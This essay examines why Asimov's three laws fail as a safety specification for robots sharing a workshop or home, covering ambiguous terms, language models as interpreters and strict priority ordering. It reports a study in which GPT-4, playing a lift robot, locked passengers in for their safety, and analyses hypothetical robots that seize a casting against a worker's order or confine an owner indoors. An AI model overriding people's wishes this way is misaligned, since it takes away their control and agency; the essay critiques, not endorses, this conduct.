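# Why Asimov's three laws fail as a design basis for robots that work alongside people

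## The three laws and what a safety specification has to do

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his stories. All three first appeared together in 1942. In substance they are:

1. First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, nor may it, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.
2. Second Law: a robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, except where such orders would conflict with the First Law.
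3. Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's *I, Robot* as a teenager. In the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck says that when he raises machine ethics with journalists or policymakers, they often reply that Asimov has already solved the problem. For a robot that shares a workplace or a home with people, that reply implies that an engineer could use the laws as the robot's safety specification, the document that fixes what the machine must and must not do.

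### Where the laws come from

Asimov started writing robot stories around 1940, partly because he was bored with the plot, common at the time, in which robots destroyed their makers, following the pattern of *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* He wanted his robots to be "machines designed by engineers", in words Clarke quotes. He imagined each one leaving the factory with what *A Question of Responsibility* calls "three engineering safeguards" in its brain.

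Asimov credited the laws to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and to a conversation on 23 December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had the laws in mind and needed only to spell them out. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" (May 1941) and all three appeared in "Runaround" (March 1942), where a robot gets stuck between obeying an order and protecting itself. Asimov took the idea for the First Law's inaction clause, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm by doing nothing, from a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough about people who would never kill but feel no great duty to keep anyone alive.

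In the stories, the laws are part of the hardware, and a robot cannot knowingly break them. Asimov needed the laws to give him material for stories, and he wrote with some relief that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that much of *I, Robot* follows the unintended results when someone changes the strength of a rule or the order of the rules.

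Clarke asks whether it is fair to read a plot device as an engineering document, and answers that the laws influence working roboticists and software developers, if only subconsciously. Asimov gave a better reason, because he made a claim about real machines that engineers can check. In a 1981 magazine essay, he wrote that the laws apply to every tool people use: a tool should be safe to handle, do its job unless the job endangers the user, and stay in one piece. When people asked whether the laws would one day govern real robots, he said yes, and added that rational human beings had no other way of dealing with robots.

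Asimov also added a fourth law that ranks above the other three. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) the machines that run the world's economy apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) names this idea the Zeroth Law. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, to let humanity come to harm. The original three laws then need new exceptions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) prints the four-law version, in which the First Law holds only where it does not violate the Zeroth. A robot may then injure one person for the good of humanity, if it can work out what that good is. A robot in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) admits that in practice it never could, since "humanity is an abstraction". A robot that fetches parts in a workshop will rarely face a decision that affects all of humanity, so the Zeroth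 Law matters for workplace safety mainly as a sign that Asimov himself found the original three incomplete.

### How the priority clauses order the laws

The Second and Third Laws each end in an exception that gives priority to the earlier laws. In conversation with Bartneck, the robot ethicist Sean Welsh gives the example of a man who orders his robot to beat a colleague with a stick. If obedience came first, the robot would do it, but the Second Law's exception means it doesn't have to obey that order. Similarly, the Third Law requires a robot to protect itself, but not by disobeying or hurting anyone. Clarke points out that a robot apparently has to let people dismantle it if they tell it to, and that it may not defend itself if doing so would injure its attacker.

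The three laws have a strict priority, so a lower law counts only when all higher laws are exactly satisfied or tied. Obeying an order or protecting the robot therefore cannot justify even a small breach of the First Law, no matter how urgent the order or how expensive the robot.

Asimov himself varied the wording slightly. In a recording that Bartneck plays, Asimov says the robot must obey "qualified personnel", whereas the printed law requires it to obey human beings in general. The difference hardly matters in a story, but on a factory floor it determines whether a passer-by can command the machine.

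### A robot among workbenches

The running example is a small workshop where a wheeled robot with one arm carries metal parts between benches at which two workers assemble pumps. No fence separates the robot from the workers, so the room is a shared workspace. A supervisor decides what the robot carries and where it goes. Occasionally a visitor walks through who has had no training with the robot and cannot predict which way it will turn. Anyone in the room can speak to the robot, and it will act on whatever it takes to be an instruction.

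Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm. In such a room, the arm can pin a hand against a bench, the gripper can drop a part, and the base can roll over a foot. These are hazards whether or not anyone has been hurt.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The same robot arm can bruise a knuckle or crush a hand, depending on its speed and force, so slowing the arm lowers the severity without removing the hazard.

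Probability is how likely the harm is over a given period of use. It depends on how often a worker reaches into the arm's path, how often the robot fails to detect this, and whether the worker can pull away in time. The visitor, who has not learned to keep clear, raises the probability.

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The crudest way to combine them is to multiply. If a bruise counts as 1 and a crushed hand as 1,000, multiplying gives a bruise every week the same risk as a crushed hand about every nineteen years. Few people would accept that the two are equal, and engineers often grade severity and probability separately and look up the risk in a table instead.

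Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. A heavy machine that moves among people always carries some, and someone has to judge whether it is acceptable. Clarke notices the same problem in Asimov's stories, where a robot often cannot act without some danger to a human and has to judge how much risk is tolerable. The First Law does not help with that judgement, because it does not specify how probable harm has to be before the robot must refrain.

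### Four demands on a specification

A safety specification sets out what a machine must and must not do, precisely enough that a test can show whether it complies. In contrast to the First Law, a simple workshop rule might forbid the robot to move its arm while any part of a person is within, say, half a metre of it. This rule could be wrong, since half a metre may be too little for a fast arm, but four properties of the rule make it possible to find that out.

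The specification's terms can be measured. Half a metre is already a measurement, and "person" becomes measurable once the designers decide which sensor readings count as a person. If their definition misses someone kneeling behind a trolley, an inspector can show that it fails to cover that worker.

A safety specification has to cover foreseeable situations, including mistakes. Workers hang jackets over sensors, visitors step backwards while taking photographs, and the power fails while the arm is holding a casting above a bench. The half-metre rule doesn't cover the wheels, so the specification needs further rules for those. Nobody can list every conceivable event, but the specification must cover the ones a competent person would expect in that room.

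Rules can conflict as more are added, so they must also be satisfiable together, meaning that in every situation the specification covers, at least one available action complies with all of them. Suppose the designers add a rule that the arm may not hold a part above a bench for more than ten seconds. If a worker leans in and stays there, then after ten seconds the arm may neither move nor stay where it is, so no available action complies with the specification. Giving one of the two rules priority would resolve this conflict, but priorities don't help when a single rule forbids every option. The First Law can do this because it prohibits both injuring people and failing to prevent harm to them.

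Finally, someone other than the designer must be able to test compliance. An inspector can push a dummy arm towards the robot two hundred times, in good light and bad, and record whether it stops. This gives evidence of how the robot behaves in those conditions but doesn't prove how it will behave in others, and a second inspector can repeat the trial. The standards that engineers use for shared workspaces rely on requirements that can be tested in this way.

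These four demands concern the form of a specification, not its content, so a rule could meet them all and still protect people badly. Failing them is worse, because then nobody can establish how well the rule protects anyone.

### Where a rule enters the robot, and who has to follow it

"Put the laws in the robot" is less clear than it sounds, since a robot has several places to put them.

The motion controller is the software closest to the motors. It controls how each joint and wheel moves, often hundreds of times a second. Rules at this level are numerical limits, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a minimum distance. Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the summary of a talk, describes a design that works close to this level. The robot blocks actions it has found to be unsafe, and its ordinary controller then chooses among the rest.

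The planner sits above the controller and picks the robot's next task and the sequence of steps. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a demonstration that placed the laws at this level, and acknowledges their "obvious shortcomings". A separate program, the governor agent, received two or three candidate tasks with a simulator's evaluation of how each would turn out, and used the laws to rank them. The researchers could then check whether the program ranked the least bad task first. This tests the ranking but not the simulator's predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that nobody will be in the aisle, the robot can still hit someone even when the ranking is correct.

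Some robots also run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. People can give such a robot its rules as written instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* calls a list of these rules a constitution, and it includes Asimov's laws among the constitutions written by hand. Before a controller can apply the First Law, somebody has to replace "injure" with a force or a speed, and before a planner can apply it, somebody has to supply predicted outcomes and a way to compare them. Only a language model can take the law word for word, and it then has to work out what the law means in each case.

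Each level prevents harms that the others don't. A speed limit in the controller applies whatever the planner or the language model outputs, whereas a written instruction depends on the model reading it correctly every time. But a speed limit can't prevent the robot from slowly handing the visitor an open bottle of solvent.

All of these are rules for robots. Asimov's laws contain none for the people who make and use them. *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be*, in The Conversation, points out that a human cannot break the laws because they apply only to robots. If the supervisor switches off a sensor to speed up deliveries and the robot then runs over the visitor's foot, only the robot has broken one of Asimov's laws. In 2010 a working group of two British research councils instead drew up five principles for the people who design, build and use robots.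 One is that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

Some rules that seem to govern robots actually govern their makers. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, the roboticist writes that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what the robot can do, and that the robot has to deliver on it. He adds that robots in shared spaces must not take away people's agency, especially when the robots are failing. Robots don't choose their own appearance, so the designer has to keep that promise. A safety specification likewise describes how a machine behaves, but people have the duty to build it that way and test it.

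### Three objections

The objection from ambiguity is that "harm", "human being" and "order" are not defined precisely enough for a machine to apply or an inspector to test. The objection from trust is that the laws make a robot obey people whether or not they should have authority over it, and give people no way to know when they can rely on the robot. The objection from speciesism, which means giving less weight to a being's interests only because of its species or kind, is that the laws protect humans and give no other being that might have interests any protection of its own.

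No single critic seems to have combined all three complaints into one case against the laws. Ambiguity is the most familiar complaint. The philosopher Chris Stokes, whose criticism Slashdot reported, starts from it, and so does *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) makes a form of the complaint about trust, faulting the laws for assuming a stable hierarchy in which a human commands and a machine executes. Speciesism is the least settled of the three as applied to robots. In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) use the word for a psychological tendency to deny humanlike capabilities to robots that seem indistinguishable from people. Their six experiments studied how people see robots, and cannot show whether a robot, or a dog in the workshop, has interests that a safety rule ought to protect.

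## Ambiguity: what counts as harm, as a human being and as an order

People often mean different things when they call the three laws ambiguous. A word may have several meanings, or one meaning with no clear boundary. A law may fail to cover a case. A robot may fail to recognise what is in front of it even when every word is clear. Each problem needs a different fix, so it matters which one a critic has found.

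### Four problems under one name

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, a paper on large language models, point out that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Suppose the workshop robot logs dropped parts, and the supervisor sees from the log that most of them fall at one worker's bench. The robot hasn't touched him, but it may have damaged his reputation. Measuring the robot can't settle whether it has harmed him, because that depends on which meaning of "harm" the designers chose.

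A word with a single meaning can still be vague. The usual example is "tall", since no exact height makes a person tall. If a robot's gripper presses a worker's forearm slightly harder each time, at some point it injures him, but the meaning of "injure" doesn't determine exactly when. An engineer can fix this by setting a numerical limit. "Harm" is vague as well as ambiguous, so designers who decide to count emotional harm must still decide how much distress is enough.

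Some situations fall outside the laws, which mention human beings, orders and the robot itself, but not other people's property. To stop the robot backing into a toolbox that holds a worker's own measuring instruments, the designers have to either stretch "harm" to cover a broken gauge or add a rule.

The remaining problem is perception. The robot's camera picks up a dark shape beside a bench, which may be a worker crouching to find a screw or a coat hanging over a stool. The worker is clearly a human being and the coat is not, but the robot lacks the information to tell which one is there. It needs a better sensor, or a rule to treat doubtful shapes as people.

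### Harm

If the arm knocks a worker's hand and leaves a bruise, it has injured him in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether so small an injury should count. Clarke notes that a robot would have to distinguish death, mortal danger and injuries that are not life-threatening, all of which the First Law treats alike. A robot that had to avoid causing even a bruise could hardly move while working close to people. If bruises don't count, someone has to decide where injury begins, which engineers do by setting numerical limits on contact.

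The First Law does not specify the period over which a robot should count harm. Suppose a robot always sets castings down at the far edge of the bench, and a worker twists to reach them four hundred times a day. After a year her shoulder hurts. A robot that checks its actions one at a time would never find a breach of the law, because each delivery was harmless. To prevent the repetitive strain, it would have to add up small effects over months. In conversation with Bartneck, Welsh similarly says that one greasy burger does little damage, but one every night for ten or twenty years might cause a heart condition.

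A robot arm that swings fast but always stops in time may still exhaust a worker who flinches at it all day. Asimov took psychological harm seriously. Clarke describes a mind-reading robot in Asimov's fiction that tells people what they want to hear, because it interprets the First Law as forbidding answers that would hurt them. A workshop robot built on that interpretation might hide a near miss. Stress also varies from person to person, so the same movement could comply with the law around regular staff who ignore it and break the law around a visitor who is frightened by it.

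The cameras that help a robot avoid people can also record who arrives late and who talks to whom. If loss of privacy counts as harm, the robot harms everyone in the room with the same cameras it uses to protect them from injury. Its designers could have it delete each image after a second, but they would first have to decide that the robot must protect privacy.

Losing a job to a robot could also count as harm. Clarke observes that robots often change or eliminate people's work, and that being replaced can damage a person's self-respect. If the robot carries parts so well that the firm needs only one assembler, the other loses her income, which may hurt her more than a broken finger would. Hardly anyone wants a robot to refuse work for that reason, but the word "harm" doesn't exclude unemployment. People exclude it because they know what a safety rule is for.

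In a home, people also choose risks for themselves. An article in The Conversation describes an elderly person who would rather risk a fall on a steep walk than live under constant monitoring. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions a related problem in medicine, where a drug may have harmful side effects but withholding it may also be harmful. A care robot is allowed to hand over the drug if harm means leaving the patient worse off on balance, but not if it means any injury at all.

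A robot's behaviour can depend heavily on how it interprets the laws. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the three laws to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and asked it to act as a lift-operating robot. In the scenario, an earlier passenger had reported a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model closed the doors and locked them in for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would now do more harm than good. This is a single dialogue with an old model, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but locking the couple in is consistent with the wording of the First Law.

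### Human being

A robot with incomplete knowledge can cause harm while it complies with the law as far as it can tell. Bartneck cites Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, in which a character supposes that one robot poisoned an arrow and another handed it to a boy, neither of them aware of the poison. In a workshop, a worker might kneel behind a loaded pallet to tighten a bolt. She is a human being on any definition, but the robot can't see her. The workshop needs a rule about places the robot can't see, for instance that it must slow to a crawl beside any stack taller than its camera. Such a rule needn't mention human beings, and an inspector can test it with a pallet and a stopwatch.

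Suppose the supervisor calls in from another site and appears life-size on a wall screen. Software that detects people by their faces and shoulders may register a person one metre away, causing the robot to stop. Under the First Law this is a mistake, because the robot cannot run her over through the screen. Under the Second Law, however, she is a human being whose orders count. If the screen is replaying yesterday's briefing, her words are not an order. A single definition of "human being" therefore won't serve both laws. The robot has to find bodies within its reach to avoid injuring people, and work out who is addressing it now to obey them.

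Designers can also define "human being" too narrowly. Clarke considers robots that recognise people by skin colour, height or accent, and Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, recalls a story in which robots count only one group as human and commit genocide without breaking the laws. Engineers could make the same mistake in a workshop without any malice. If they test their person detector only on standing adults, it may miss a visitor in a wheelchair, and the robot will treat her as an object while still complying with the First Law as its makers defined it.

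Clarke and Bartneck also ask where a person ends and a machine begins. If the gripper crushes a worker's artificial hand, he feels no pain but can't assemble pumps the next day, and it is unclear whether the robot has injured a human being or damaged equipment.

### Order

Clarke points out that a robot has to distinguish an order from a casual request. Even a sincere order can leave too much unsaid. In one of Asimov's stories, someone tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is far stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism.

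A joke can be phrased as an order. Suppose a worker whose third casting has just cracked tells the robot to throw it in the river. His colleagues know he doesn't mean it because they hear his tone and know what castings cost. The First Law won't stop the robot from obeying if nobody would be hurt.

A raised palm may mean "stop" or "hello", or the worker may be reaching for a shelf. Designers can avoid having to interpret the gesture by making the robot stop for every raised palm. They should do so because an unnecessary stop wastes only a few seconds, while someone could lose a hand if the robot misses a real signal to stop. A wave that could mean either "come here" or "go away" has no such safe default when someone may be standing on either side of the robot.

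Orders also go out of date, and the Second Law contains no rule about when they lapse. Clarke discusses the command "Do absolutely nothing until I call you!" A person would still eat and sleep, and would stop waiting once it was clear the call could never come. A robot that took the words literally might wait forever, and an attacker could disable a robot guard with such an order. In the workshop, the supervisor might tell the robot to keep the spare valves at the left-hand bench until she says otherwise, and then leave for another job.

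Finally, two workers may each order the robot to bring them the last pump housing. Welsh thinks some disagreements are easy to settle. If one person orders a drink and another forbids it, the robot could follow a rule against serving people who are already drunk. But if one passenger tells a self-driving car to go left and another tells it to go right, the car needs more information to rank the orders. He suggests that a robot could do nothing or call a control centre for help. Clarke reports that in Asimov's later novels, a robot that finds two courses equally bad picks one unpredictably and sticks to it. Any of these responses would be fine for a pump housing, but doing nothing may be the worst choice for a car approaching a junction. Designers have to settle such conflicts in advance, and the Second Law gives them no ranking because it grants every human being the same authority.

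### From hard cases to an objection

The argument that these cases support has two premises:

1. A safety specification needs terms that a machine can apply, since the robot must act on them with nobody there to explain and an inspector must be able to tell whether it acted correctly.
2. "Harm", "human being" and "order" need human judgement before they give an answer about a strained shoulder, a face on a screen or a raised palm.

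The three laws are therefore not yet a safety specification, though they could still serve as a statement of aims that engineers then turn into something testable. The argument also assumes that the robot can't supply the judgement itself. That assumption seemed safe in 2009, but it is now the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Singer quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the laws "are in English" and asked how anyone was supposed to program that.

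Chris Stokes, a philosopher at Wuhan University, argues that the First Law fails because language is ambiguous and because some ethical problems are too complicated for a yes or no answer (quoted in Mind Matters News' *The Three Laws of Robotics Have Failed the Robots*). Better definitions would not solve the second problem, because people who agreed on exactly what harm is could still disagree about whether to lock down a city. But this is a weaker objection to a safety specification, because a robot can stop its arm without solving a moral problem, and a crude yes or no is enough wherever the cautious answer is acceptable. Stokes makes a stronger objection when he adds that a machine could follow the letter of the laws and defeat their purpose. For example, a robot that counted only broken skin as injury could keep squeezing a worker's hand.

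In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Salge and Polani argue that robots perceive the world so differently from people that even a simple concept like harm has no obvious connection to what a robot senses. Even a robot with perfect English would face ambiguity, since lawyers still argue in court about what constitutes harm, and the short amendments to the US Constitution have led to decades of interpretation. Salge and Polani think the Second Law demands even more, because the robot must be able to interpret any order. They propose replacing the laws' wording with empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. But the robot still has to find the human in the scene and estimate what she can do and perceive, so a worker hidden behind a pallet is as much of a problem for their measure as for Asimov's laws.

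Richard Coyne argued in 2015 that better wording would not solve the problem. He cited Ugo Pagallo, who has written on the law of robots and blames the difficulty on how abstract and general Asimov's laws are. Coyne replied that the difficulty lies in applying rules, however detailed, even if they are written in formal logic. He drew on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that applying a text is part of understanding it from the beginning.

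If Coyne is right, his point counts against every rule. Even a rule that stops the arm when a person comes within half a metre requires somebody to decide which sensor readings indicate a person. But some rules require less judgement than others. Two inspectors with a tape measure will nearly always agree about half a metre, but they could easily disagree about whether the arm's speed is harming the staff. The strongest form of the objection to the laws is that they leave so much undecided when the robot has to move.

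Software developers who tried to use the laws met the same difficulty. *TrustAgent* (2024) adopted them, plus the Zeroth Law, as general safety rules for language-model agents. It reported that such abstract rules can be hard for the agents to understand and that "harm" and "humanity" can be interpreted in many ways. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to judge answers against the four laws, with a "neutral" label for answers that don't clearly violate them but may be ambiguous. That label is reasonable for sorting text, but a robot in the middle of a movement must either continue or stop, even when the case is ambiguous.

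*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how to avoid the ambiguity by giving every possible outcome a numerical value and letting the robot calculate what to do. Numbers are easier for a machine to apply, but someone still has to make the judgement that the word "harm" leaves open, for example by deciding that a bruise counts as 5 and a loss of privacy as 3.

### Human law also uses open terms

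The objection may demand too much of language, since legal rules are full of words like "harm" and people live under them reasonably well. Lawyers use the term "open texture" for the fact that no wording can settle every future case in advance. Foresight Institute's *Robo-ethics paper and open texture risk* notes that lawyers recognised this problem well before roboticists did, and illustrates it with an example at a lunch counter. A man finishes his coffee, leaves a dime at his place, pays at the register and goes. Another customer slides the dime along to his own place, then pays and leaves too. A sensor could track the coin to the millimetre and still miss that the second customer has passed off someone else's tip as his own, which any waiter would see.

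Courts have more than a law's wording to guide them. As He and colleagues explain, American agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and legislatures can amend a law that causes trouble. Judges follow earlier rulings and use established principles of interpretation, called canons, to narrow the possible readings. Some laws are still too vague, and a court may refuse to enforce a criminal law if people can't tell what it forbids. Similar institutions could make the First Law clearer over time. For example, after the first case of a strained shoulder, a tribunal might rule that strain is harm, and every workshop would then have to limit how often a worker reaches across the bench.

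So a rule with open words can still be useful. But courts usually interpret a rule after somebody has complained, sometimes years later, and a robot with its arm in motion can't wait for a ruling. As regulations and rulings settle more of what the rule means, more of the protection comes from them. A First Law with a thousand rulings attached might well be a specification, but an inspector would be testing the robot against the rulings.

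Two contributors to Mind Matters News suggest a different role for general rules. Brendan Dixon points out that no surviving legal case cites the Law of Hammurabi, although it was the most frequently copied of the ancient codes. He thinks such codes taught people how to decide wisely rather than dictating their decisions. Jonathan Bartlett argues that Asimov's laws should become rules for the people who make robots, because they are written in ordinary language, which suits people. An engineer who reads that robots must be built with human safety in mind has weeks to work out what this means for a machine that carries castings, and colleagues who can tell her if she is wrong.

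### Language models as interpreters

Language models give at least a partial answer to Wilson's question about how to program English, because they can apply some judgement when a robot has to act. A current model will usually recognise the remark about the river as a joke, and can work out that an order from a supervisor who has left the firm may no longer apply.

There is evidence that context can settle what words mean, at least where somebody meant something definite. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) examines why anyone should trust language models with interpretation, where there is usually no agreed answer to check against. It therefore uses a legal problem that does have one, namely which term the parties to a contract would have written. It found that different legal actors and methods of interpretation could accurately recover the parties' intent from the surrounding context. The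 First Law has no such intent behind it. Asimov valued the ambiguity because it gave him plots, and nothing he intended in 1942 settles whether a robot should count a worker's stress as harm.

If no fact settles what a word like "harm" means, a robot should at least interpret it the same way each time. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports, as earlier studies had, that language models' interpretations of legal language are unstable. A study by He and colleagues measured how far models disagree with each other. They adapted 56 rules from the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked five other models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

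To measure the size of a disagreement, they used entropy. If *p*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who give the verdict *y*, the disagreement about a case is

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*).

When all five models give the same verdict, *D* is zero. With logarithms to base 2, a split of four to one gives about 0.72 and a split of three to two about 0.97. He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to interpret them, using twelve strategies based on legal canons, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. Disagreement was generally at or near its highest without these instructions, though not every strategy helped with every rule. The models were mid-sized open models judging chat, so the figures don't carry over to a robot that runs on a stronger model. But the results do show that designers can make interpretation more consistent by specifying the method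 as well as the rule.

Models can also agree on a question that people dispute. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. All 29 graders agreed where the regulations specified how to grade. Where they didn't, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models ended up at or near the majority's. A firm that asked several models whether stress counts as harm might get the same answer from nearly all of them and wrongly conclude that the matter was settled.

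Testing is harder too. Clarke points out that anyone who built the laws into robots would have to detect faulty or altered versions of them. If a robot uses a language model to classify harm, the result may depend on the wording of the instructions and may change when the supplier updates the model. An inspector can keep the model and the wording fixed and run thousands of cases. But to mark the results she needs the right answers, so somebody must already have decided whether stress, strain and loss of privacy count as harm. Once written down, those decisions can go straight into the specification.

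Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a model picks one reading of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about its meaning. They accept that a model often has to choose a single reading to be useful. But when a court or public body settles the meaning of a word, people can usually see who decided and why, and they can appeal. Leaving the choice to a model shifts the power to decide to the companies that design and deploy it. If the workshop robot's model doesn't count stress as harm, the two workers will only notice that the arm keeps moving fast. They can complain to the supervisor, but she didn't choose that reading and may not know that the word needed interpreting.

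## The duty to prevent harm and the strict order of the laws

Clear definitions would not be enough to make the laws work. Suppose the workshop's designers define harm as any injury that needs first aid, a human being as any living person in the room, and an order as any instruction that begins with the robot's name. An inspector could then tell afterwards whether anyone had been harmed, but the robot has to choose what to do beforehand, when it can only estimate how likely harm is.

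### Ranking options by their risks

If a robot knew how each action would turn out, it could obey the First Law by discarding every action that ends in an injury, then use the Second Law to choose among the rest. When outcomes are uncertain, no action is certain to be harmless, since someone could trip over even a parked robot. The closest the robot can come to obeying the First Law is to minimize the chance of harm.

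We can then write each option as a triple (*h*, *d*, *s*), where *h* is the probability that a person comes to harm, *d* is the probability that the robot disobeys an order, and *s* is the probability that it damages itself. Lower numbers are better. Because of the inaction clause, *h* includes harm the robot could have prevented as well as harm it causes.

The laws' priority clauses determine how to compare two triples. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries use it: a word beginning with "a" comes before every word beginning with "b", whatever letters follow. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, define it as comparing entries from first to last until two differ. That entry decides, and the rest are irrelevant. So option 1 beats option 2 if

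- *h*₁ < *h*₂, or
- *h*₁ = *h*₂ and *d*₁ < *d*₂, or
- *h*₁ = *h*₂, *d*₁ = *d*₂ and *s*₁ < *s*₂.

Shakerinava and colleagues liken such orderings to Asimov's laws and identify an assumption that leads to them. Under this assumption, which they call "Safety First", one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every option without that chance. From this and some standard assumptions about consistent preferences, they prove that an agent must choose the option with the higher probability of safety and consider anything else only when those probabilities are equal. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020), which uses the same ordering for games that involve chance, compares the objective that decides between two options to a tiebreaker.

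The Second Law therefore matters only when two options have exactly the same *h*. This rarely happens, since *h* depends on distances, speeds and guesses about where people will walk, which vary continuously. Suppose the robot rounds its estimates to the nearest trillionth, and they are spread evenly between zero and two in a million. This gives about two million possible values, so two options tie about once in two million comparisons. If the robot makes 500 choices a day, an order will affect what it does about once every eleven years. The Third Law matters even less often, because the options must also tie on disobedience.

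Exact ties do occur when nothing the robot does could affect anyone's safety, for instance when it is locked in an empty storeroom overnight. Clarke describes another case from Asimov's fiction, in which a robot that knows it can't save someone doesn't have to destroy itself trying, because the First Law no longer applies and the Third applies instead. Every option's triple then has *h* = 1. But the robot has to be certain that it can't save the person. If throwing itself under a falling press had one chance in a billion of saving them, the options would no longer be tied and the robot would have to do it.

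### The robot that never delivers

The supervisor orders the robot to take a pump housing to the left-hand bench. The robot estimates the risks as follows:

| Option | Harm to a person | Disobedience | Damage to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the part | 1.0 in a million | 0 | 5 in a million |
| Wait where it is | 0.9 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million |

The robot waits because waiting has the lower probability of harm. The supervisor can repeat the order or explain that the customer is about to cancel, but neither changes the estimated probabilities of harm, and the robot never delivers anything as long as those estimates stay the same.

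The difference between the two options is one injury in ten million deliveries. At 200 deliveries a day and 250 working days a year, that is one injury in 200 years. Most people would accept that risk to have a working robot, but under strict priority neither the number of deliveries nor the robot's own survival can make up for it. If the robot could reduce 0.9 to 0.89 by driving into a flooded pit that would ruin its motors, it would have to do so.

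*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot may refuse to drive out for a coffee because the trip could violate the higher rule "don't kill". The paper still supports strict priority for the instruction to shut down, partly because complying with it involves much less ambiguity and uncertainty. It is clear whether someone has pressed a stop button, and if nobody has, every option complies equally well and the robot can choose among them using its other rules.

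Strict priority can work when the robot can satisfy the top rule exactly. The First Law is a poor top rule because a working robot can never reduce the chance of harm to zero. Shakerinava and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own theory, which they consider appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off. They add that such cases may be less common in practice.

Strict priority also gives the robot a reason to delay. Clarke points out that a robot could act immediately or collect more data and perhaps find a better option, which can lead to "paralysis by analysis". If nobody is in danger in the meantime, a robot that follows the laws strictly should keep calculating as long as this might lower *h* at all. A worker who has ordered it to bring a part must keep waiting, because obeying orders ranks below preventing harm.

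### When standing by is the greater risk

Suppose a worker decides to carry a heavy casting himself and tells the robot to leave it alone. His risk of injury from lifting it is 20 in a million, while the robot could move it at a risk of 1.0 in a million. If we ignore damage to the robot, leaving the casting has the triple (20 in a million, 0, 0) and taking it has (1.0 in a million, 1, 0). The robot compares the first entries before the others, so it takes the casting against his wishes. It would do the same if his risk from lifting were only 1.1 in a million.

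If the First Law had no inaction clause, the robot would count only the harm it caused. It would then stand still, because waiting would carry a risk of 0.9 in a million and moving the casting a risk of 1.0 in a million. The ban on injuring people therefore makes the robot idle and the duty to prevent harm makes it interfere, regardless of what the worker wants.

The duty to prevent harm also extends beyond the casting. The robot might lower *h* further by hiding the worker's motorcycle keys, or by holding a ladder steady all day when it should be carrying parts.

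*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* asks whether a home robot should stop its owner from going out because traffic is dangerous. Confining her could also harm her, so the paper concludes that the robot would have no way to follow the First Law. That goes slightly too far, since a robot that could estimate both risks would choose the smaller one. But the owner would then have to live with a robot that confines her whenever it judges going out to be the greater risk.

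Suppose a woman's walk to the shops carries a risk of 0.5 in a million, and an afternoon indoors 0.3 in a million. A robot that considers only that day's risks would lock the door to keep her in, while one that looks ten years ahead may calculate that sitting indoors is bad for her heart and make her go out when she would rather read. Her wishes count only as orders under the Second Law, which the First Law overrides, so they make no difference unless the risks are equal.

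Designers could try to stop a robot from locking a person in for her own safety by treating the loss of liberty as a harm. The robot would then leave the door open, because locking her in would be certain to harm her. But it also couldn't grab her arm as she stepped in front of a bus, because that would certainly restrain her, whereas the bus might still miss her. To allow the rescue, the designers would have to include severity in the First Law and decide how many afternoons of confinement are as bad as a death.

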